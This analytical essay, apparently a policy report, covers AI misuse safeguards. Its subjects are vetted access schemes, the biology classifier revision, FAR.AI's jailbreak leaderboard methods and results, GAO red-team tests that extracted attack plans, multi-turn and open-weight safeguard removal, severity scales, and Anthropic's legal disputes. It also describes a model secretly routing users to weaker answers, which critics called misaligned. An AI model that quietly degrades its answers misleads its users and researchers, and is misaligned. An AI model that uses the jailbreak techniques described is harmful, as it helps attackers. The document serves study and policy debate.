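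Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model properly, because a researcher who unknowingly received weakened answers would publish results that understated the model's ability. Lambert also argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is "categorically misaligned".

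Anthropic reversed the policy a day after launch and said it would openly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Secrecy would have had some security value, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try different wording. But users who don't know that a request was mistakenly blocked can't report the mistake, rephrase the request or switch to another model, so the developer loses one way to find false positives.

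Some critics objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. One told his followers that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress, according to Fortune (2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, Lambert tries to separate the harmful measures from the rest and argues that one misplaced element can badly damage an otherwise comprehensive safety policy. Other reactions were much more positive. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, wrote that Fable 5 considerably outperformed almost every other public model he had used, and did not dwell on the restrictions.

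### What the biology revision could fix

Before launch, Anthropic tested the underlying model on part of the design of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy, and found that it outperformed specialised models without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic launched the model with a very broad classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, and says the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months.

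The safeguards probably deprived biologists of a lot of useful help. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Most biologists outside the company couldn't use it. Later in the summer, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that the company's most capable model still blocked life science research while Anthropic prepared an access scheme.

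For the August revision, Anthropic consulted internal and external experts and described harmless uses in much more detail in the classifier's constitution. The revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret their lab results, explain their symptoms or teach them biology, and it could give doctors more help with clinical work.

Anthropic also says that the revised model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. The revision therefore helped most where the text of a request shows that it is harmless. A question about a cholesterol test has little to do with weapons, but one about altering a virus could come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and rewriting the constitution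 can't supply information about the sender.

### Vetting the person instead of the request

Trusted access supplies some of that information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people want help writing code that exploits a software flaw, and that 100 of them plan an attack. If their requests look identical, a classifier can stop the 100 only by also stopping the other 99,900. Now suppose the developer checks everyone's identity and work, and approves 90% of the honest applicants and 1% of the attackers. It would give access to 89,910 defenders and one attacker. The share of attackers among users would fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 90,000, but 9,990 honest people would still lack access.

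The calculation assumes that the person who passed the check is the person using the account. A criminal who steals an approved account can do everything its owner could, which is why these schemes have strict login rules. Vetting also can't guarantee that an approved tester will attack only systems whose owners have agreed to the test. Anthropic asks some applicants to confirm that they get permission before every test, and it requires most participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

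Anthropic's first scheme of this kind, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026. Anthropic worked with the US government to select a small group of organisations that protect important software. It gave them Claude Mythos Preview and later let them upgrade to Mythos 5. According to IDM, new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and it gave priority to critical infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers.

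Larger numbers of defenders go through a separate scheme, which Anthropic reorganised in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a company's systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
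| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For the second tier, Anthropic asks for evidence such as a recognised testing accreditation, public credit for finding a flaw or a redacted test report. It reviews third-tier applicants with the US government. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses at every tier, and approval doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. Biologists apply to a separate life sciences programme.

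The checks can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) said Claude blocked his work one morning and Anthropic approved him that afternoon, after verifying his identity. That was before Fable 5, and applicants for the second tier now wait longer because demand is high.

### OpenAI's version

The Blue tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders a general-purpose model without the outer filters that screen security requests. The Red tier offers models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI controls access through identity checks, monitoring, rules on approved uses and legal declarations. Since September, it has also required individuals to log in with a physical security key.

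OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue access made almost no difference on this test because the model's safety training still led it to refuse after OpenAI had removed the filters. OpenAI had to train a different model to get different answers. An earlier one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and researchers who had passed the checks complained that it kept refusing them. The test covers only advanced work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue access helps with everyday defence, the use OpenAI recommends it for.

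GPT-6 Astra came with tighter limits because OpenAI had rated its hacking ability as Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Blue users were to get access later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and people who protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations. OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk based on what it knows about them.

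### Smaller defenders

These programmes give two companies considerable power over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to models as a new source of competitive advantage, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. If a large bank gets the strongest model and a small bank doesn't, attackers have another reason to target the small bank.

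Anthropic has tried to leave room for small firms. A testing company without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two testers with suitable certificates and can provide a recent report or client reference. New firms and people who work alone can't qualify this way, and independent researchers can't get beyond the first tier however skilled they are. OpenAI's scheme is more open to individuals because it offers both tiers to those it approves.

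Meeting the security requirements for Red Team Access also costs money, because they include background checks, devices that the organisation controls and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. A company that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions, so a start-up can't build one on this access.

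Both companies subsidise defenders who have little money. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The subsidies don't remove the need for approval or provide staff to fix the flaws the model finds. In OpenAI's effort to secure open-source software, AI-assisted reviews had found 858 possible flaws in 41 projects, and maintainers had accepted 143 fixes.

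Another approach avoids giving people direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs, but they cannot send it other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because users receive only a specific result, such as a repair. This approach should suit small organisations that have no security specialists and would never qualify for the higher tiers. Some risk remains, since Anthropic notes elsewhere that people can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw by studying the repair.

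### Users abroad

Defenders outside the United States may struggle to get access to a model even with better evidence that they are honest. After the June export order, Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. At the end of the month, when Fable 5 was about to return worldwide, the company was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

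An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company may turn down an applicant because of the laws where the organisation operates, the risk that someone will divert the model to another use, or the risk that someone will force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible because an honest company can't always refuse its own government. But a hospital's security contractor can't change its country's laws, and attackers may still target the hospital.

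Most foreign defenders don't need the highest tier. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and Fable 5.1 and its successor are available worldwide. But if a team wants to test a foreign power grid with the least restricted model, its application goes through a review involving the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

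## Whether strong safeguards on some models reduce harm overall

Even if Anthropic vetted its users perfectly, a person it turned away could try another company's model or download one. The harm a safeguard prevents therefore depends on what else that person can use.

Suppose a well-guarded model refuses everyone who wants to misuse it. Let d be the share of those people who go on to try another model, s the chance that the other model gives them usable help, and h the harm they can then do, as a fraction of what they could have done with the first model. The safeguard then reduces total harm by

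1 − d × s × h.

In an invented example, if 80% of people switch to a second model that is just as capable and 90% of them succeed, the safeguard on the first model prevents 28% of the harm. If the second model enabled only a quarter as much harm, the safeguard would prevent 82%. If the two models were equally capable but better safeguards on the second cut the chance of success to 10%, it would prevent 92%. The developer of the first model doesn't control how many people switch, how often they succeed or how much harm the second model enables.

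None of the tests described here measured how many people switch to another model after a refusal. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that a refused attacker will try several models until they find a weak one, give up, or attract the attention of security staff. There is more evidence on how often the alternative models help and how capable they are.

### The same attacks on four models

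*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four developers. The attacks covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 harmful requests, half of them technical requests that outside specialists had checked and half with an obvious harmful purpose.

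The researchers built the attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it then worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%). An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found it compliant, relevant and at least half as detailed as a checklist required.

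| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. The model also answered 15 of the 180 technical requests without a jailbreak when the researchers asked each one ten times. In this test without jailbreaks, Fable 5's outer filters blocked every request before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters let most of the chemical weapons requests through, but the model itself refused them.

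Even on the four weak models, the random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That goes further than the paper, where $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in *at least one* domain.

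The dollar figures also depend heavily on how the researchers calculate them. The $58 is their total spending on random attacks against Grok divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but tests it on about a hundred requests to be sure it is reliable. Cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest domain under the first method, at $24, but under the second they cost $206, the most of the four domains in which Grok failed. The models ranked in the same order whichever method the researchers used, so the ranking deserves more confidence than any of the prices. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

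### What a thousand failures can rule out

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol leave room for a surprising number of working attacks. If a fraction r of all possible attacks of this kind worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰.

The test can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that about 0.3% of random attacks work, or about one in 330. Timm and colleagues calculate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so a 0.3% success rate would mean that roughly 300,000 or more of them work.

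The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning. It is the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists, and it depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. If they had tried twice as many and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled, even though the models were the same.

People who checked 600 of the answers also found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the graders missed that share throughout, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and a borderline jailbreak of the stronger models could have gone unnoticed.

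These findings apply only to attacks that follow a fixed script. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can work especially well against the best-defended models. A skilled team can break safeguards that withstand 1,500 scripted attacks, as UK AISI's testers did with GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards before its launch.

The Fable 5 result also reflects the safeguards in place in mid-July, when FAR.AI tested the model. By then Anthropic had added the stricter cyber filter but had not yet loosened the biology classifier. The leaderboard scores only harmful requests, so refusing harmless ones does not lower a model's score.

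Even with these limits, the gap between the models is far too large to be due to chance. The success rate of scripted attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least six times 0.3%, the highest rate consistent with the test results for the stronger pair. In July 2026, it made sense for someone with ordinary skills to try Grok after Claude refused a request.

### Four chatbots in under twelve hours

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, got much worse results for every company. Its investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026, and it published its report on November 18. According to MeriTalk, the investigators randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario involving explosives and two to one involving the electrical grid. All four at first refused or otherwise resisted, but within 12 hours of testing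 each had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. The GAO withheld its prompts and methods and did not disclose which product gave which answers.

The investigators consulted experts and judged the resulting plans largely viable. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, an Associated Press article published by WFTV, reports that they found errors in the details. The investigators also assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that their report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest.

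Anthropic objected that without a comparison group the tests couldn't show how much the chatbots had helped. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, the GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work. This gap is serious because if the investigators could have made equally good plans with a search engine in the same 12 hours, blocking the chatbots would have prevented very little.

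The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the GAO's trials were too few to compare the companies, since it tested each product only once. If testers like these succeeded only half the time, all four tests would still succeed about 6% of the time. The tests show that a determined person could get past each product's safeguards that spring, but they don't show that people usually can.

### How both results can be true

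Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the GAO's tests, which used Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. All four companies told the GAO that their products had improved since. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that OpenAI tried the investigators' requests on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model refused the requests behind the three ChatGPT answers that had fallen short of company policy. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this.

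Newer models probably aren't the whole explanation, since FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. The two groups defined success differently. FAR.AI's attack had to work on three quarters of a domain's requests, while the GAO needed enough answers to assemble one plan. FAR.AI also chose technical requests with little or no legitimate use. Planning an attack involves many ordinary questions, and one company told the GAO that about a third of its product's answers were benign. A classifier can hardly block those, for the same reason that it struggles with innocent-looking steps in a cyberattack. The topic also matters, because the same model can be far easier to jailbreak in one field than in another.

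The GAO's investigators could also change their approach after each refusal. Cisco, a networking and security company, tested how much this helps on 15 models from five developers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate against Claude models rises from a few percent for single messages to between 11% and 16% when the attacker adapts over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rises from about 18% to 73%. The order of the models also changes. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly against single messages but best of all the models against attacks over a conversation, so a ranking like FAR.AI's may not hold for an attacker who keeps trying.

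Another investigation suggests that an unskilled person refused by one chatbot could easily find another that would help. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violence. According to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), eight of the ten chatbots they tried gave practical help.

After the GAO's testing ended, one company suspended an investigator's account. This is some evidence that monitoring can detect misuse, but the investigator already had the information.

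### Models that anyone can alter

A developer can fix weak safeguards on a hosted model because it still runs the model and can add a classifier at any time. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can switch off its filters and train away its refusals, and the developer can't restore them. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) mentions work on removing safeguards in this way from both open-weight and proprietary models. With a proprietary model, the extra training takes place on the developer's computers, where the company can inspect it or refuse.

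FAR.AI's leaderboard project relied on such substitutes. The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, to write many of the harmful requests and to produce the sample answers on which the grading checklists were based. They also chose open-weight models to rate the technical requests, because proprietary models often refused.

The harm that an altered open-weight model makes possible depends on how far it trails the best closed models. Schneier expected openly available models to match Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in less than a year. The security company F5 Labs (2026) reported in July that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zai, scored 51.1% on F5 Labs' capability measure, within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for capability, so GLM-5.2 was further behind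 the best model than it was behind Opus 4.8. The company also observed that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing in capability but not in security.

A general capability score may understate or overstate the gap between models in dangerous skills. For example, a model could come close to Opus 4.8 on everyday tasks and still be much worse at finding obscure software flaws. F5, which sells security products, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 on its security measure, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. But Grok 4.3, a closed model, scored only 16.25. Developers can guard a model well if they keep it closed, but some had not done so.

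In December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards that also found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate. Most of the figures in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* measure other problems, such as hidden instructions in a document that hijack a model working for an honest user, rather than how well a model resists its own user. The tracker did find that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

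An altered open-weight model helps every time, so s is 1 and the safeguard on the stronger model prevents 1 − d × h of the harm. If 80% of refused people switch and the open model enables 30% as much harm, the safeguard prevents 76% of the harm. Once the open model has caught up completely, the safeguard prevents only 20%, because the other 20% of people don't bother to switch or don't know how. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware or a rented server, which should stop some people from switching. The benefit of guarding a new model is therefore largest just after release and then shrinks, unless developers of open-weight models fall further behind or decide not to publish their most dangerous ones.

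### Grading a jailbreak by what else can do the job

Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, told WIRED that jailbreaks differ in severity, so FAR.AI's results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety. FAR.AI had checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct or gave an attacker anything new.

Two proposed scales for cyber jailbreaks try to measure this. Anthropic published a draft in July with levels from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up four scores:

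- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise, for instance if the developer can't fix the problem soon.

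The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released its own version in November. It uses nearly the same four ratings, each from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that capability gain again matters most and limits how high or low the final rating can go. A jailbreak gets the top mark for capability gain if it makes a model about as useful for attacks as it would be with no safeguards. The Forum asked for comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the scale before then.

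Both scales account for whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell flaw would therefore have scored above zero on Anthropic's scale in December 2021 but scores zero now, no matter how public or easy to use the jailbreak is. The Forum gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline, which may score zero because attackers can already buy that service.

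Measuring severity this way helps developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. They can't fix them all at once, and should start with the ones that give attackers something new. A shared scale would also have been useful in June, when weaker models proved able to reproduce the results behind the Fable 5 export controls.

But an output's score can fall for different reasons. Log4Shell became less dangerous because everyone learned about it, including the people who had to repair their software. The score can also fall because a rival releases a badly guarded model that can find an equally serious unknown flaw. In that case, attackers have gained a new tool, and defenders may know nothing about the flaw.

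Taken literally, the method can give two dangerous jailbreaks a score of zero. Suppose only two models can carry out a certain attack, and criminals have a jailbreak for each. Either jailbreak gives them nothing they can't already get from the other model, so by this method neither developer has a serious problem to fix. But if both developers fixed their jailbreaks, nobody could carry out the attack. As more models have weak safeguards, it becomes easier for each company to use the others' weaknesses to justify not fixing its own.

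The Forum's scale carries this risk because, according to Tom's Hardware, the alternatives that can keep a score low include other language models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could also include such models. A better baseline would count only alternatives that nobody can withdraw, such as public scanners and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It would exclude a rival's hosted model, because the developer could still fix it.

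FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard avoids the problem by setting the same requirement for every developer, whatever the others do. A model fails if known or easily found attacks from a published set can reliably get it to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that other companies already use, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the models they buy to meet it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both have failed it in July. A government could use a standard like this to set the minimum that any hosted model must withstand, and a severity scale to decide what to fix first.

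## Two disputes of 2026 between Anthropic and the US government

The US government had no such standard when it twice took action over Anthropic's safeguards in 2026, pushing in opposite directions. In February and March, it punished the company for keeping two restrictions in a usage policy. In June, it barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after researchers got past one of the model's safeguards.

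### Two restrictions in a contract

Anthropic sued over the punishment in two courts, and much of the evidence comes from one of those cases. Judge Rita Lin set out that evidence in August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Pentagon officials spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

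National security customers used a separate version called Claude Gov. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The military's usage policy was also looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two prohibitions were only contractual promises, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used the model.

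In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping the prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, for reasons Amodei later made public.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought Anthropic was asking for a veto. He told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Having to call would be a serious problem if a commander needed an answer within minutes. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use, and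 Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

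Amodei refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also ordered every company that does business with the military to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had cut off access to Claude. Yet the negotiations continued. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

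Anthropic and the Pentagon never reached a deal, and the Pentagon had other suppliers that would accept its terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed that agreement's protections as "safety theater".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems without the usual procedures for banning a contractor. Section 4713 comes from a later, broader law on supply chain security. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

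| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Key wording | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Who ruled | Judge Lin in San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did officials retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
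| Did Anthropic get fair process? | No | Yes |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25) |

Lin's finding on free speech depended on what had changed between 2025 and February 2026. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised its product. The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic.

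The government's own conduct also made the charge of sabotage hard to believe. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the military kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

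Lin read section 3252 as covering hidden sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. The section also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures won't work and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees didn't discuss any alternative. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban all business between contractors and Anthropic.

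Lin still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, thought this wasn't enough. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to that worry. In April, its judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion upholding the designation, and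 Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Clearinghouse summary reports that she argued Anthropic did fit it, but this is probably an error, since that view would have been a reason to join the majority.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". He wrote that the question under section 4713 is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In the majority's view, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The judges observed that these restrictions had more than once blocked tasks requested by government users (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority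 worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

That reasoning applies to safety training as well as to contract terms. Lin had examined the same fear, and she explained in her order that Anthropic can't alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors test before anyone uses it. The refusals that government lawyers kept citing happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

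The majority's fear has some basis, because testing can miss a refusal that happens only in rare circumstances. But the same fear applies to any model with safety training. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The two rulings are compatible on intent because the laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are hard to reconcile on the government's motive. Lin thought officials were punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while Katsas and Rao thought they were responding to its refusal of an essential contract term. Both explanations may be partly true, since Anthropic refused the term and publicly explained why at almost the same time.

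### What the ruling means for other suppliers

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

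They have reason to worry, because if a restriction built into a model can make its developer a supply chain risk regardless of motive, any supplier whose model refuses a military request could be labelled one. The obvious precaution is to sell the military a version trained to refuse fewer requests. The ruling covers only defence work, so it gives developers no legal reason to weaken the public version.

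On November 18, the administration opposed a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open then, and the two sides hadn't settled. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies can still use Claude, because Lin blocked Trump's wider ban.

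The designation doesn't seem to have crippled Anthropic. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, but she suspended most of them in March. Anthropic went public on November 19 at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer might have had to give in. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, limits that go well beyond the two restrictions in the court record.

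### How one bypass took Fable 5 offline

By the time of the June dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon had been in court for three months. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with unusually cautious classifiers. Amazon researchers found a way of prompting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report and imposed export controls on June 12.

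The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that it also affected Anthropic's own staff, many of whom were born abroad and need the models for their work. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

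Amodei and his colleagues objected when they heard the controls were coming. An Anthropic source told Axios that they had called the bypass relatively simple, said other models could do the same, and denied that it showed a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The denial is hard to accept as it stands, because the researchers got help that the classifiers were supposed to block, and Anthropic then trained a better classifier. Anthropic's stronger argument is that the bypass only reached the safety margin.

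Anthropic later tested this argument by giving other models the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in the Amazon report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so an American export order could hardly keep it from foreign users. If Anthropic's results are right, the controls took away little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

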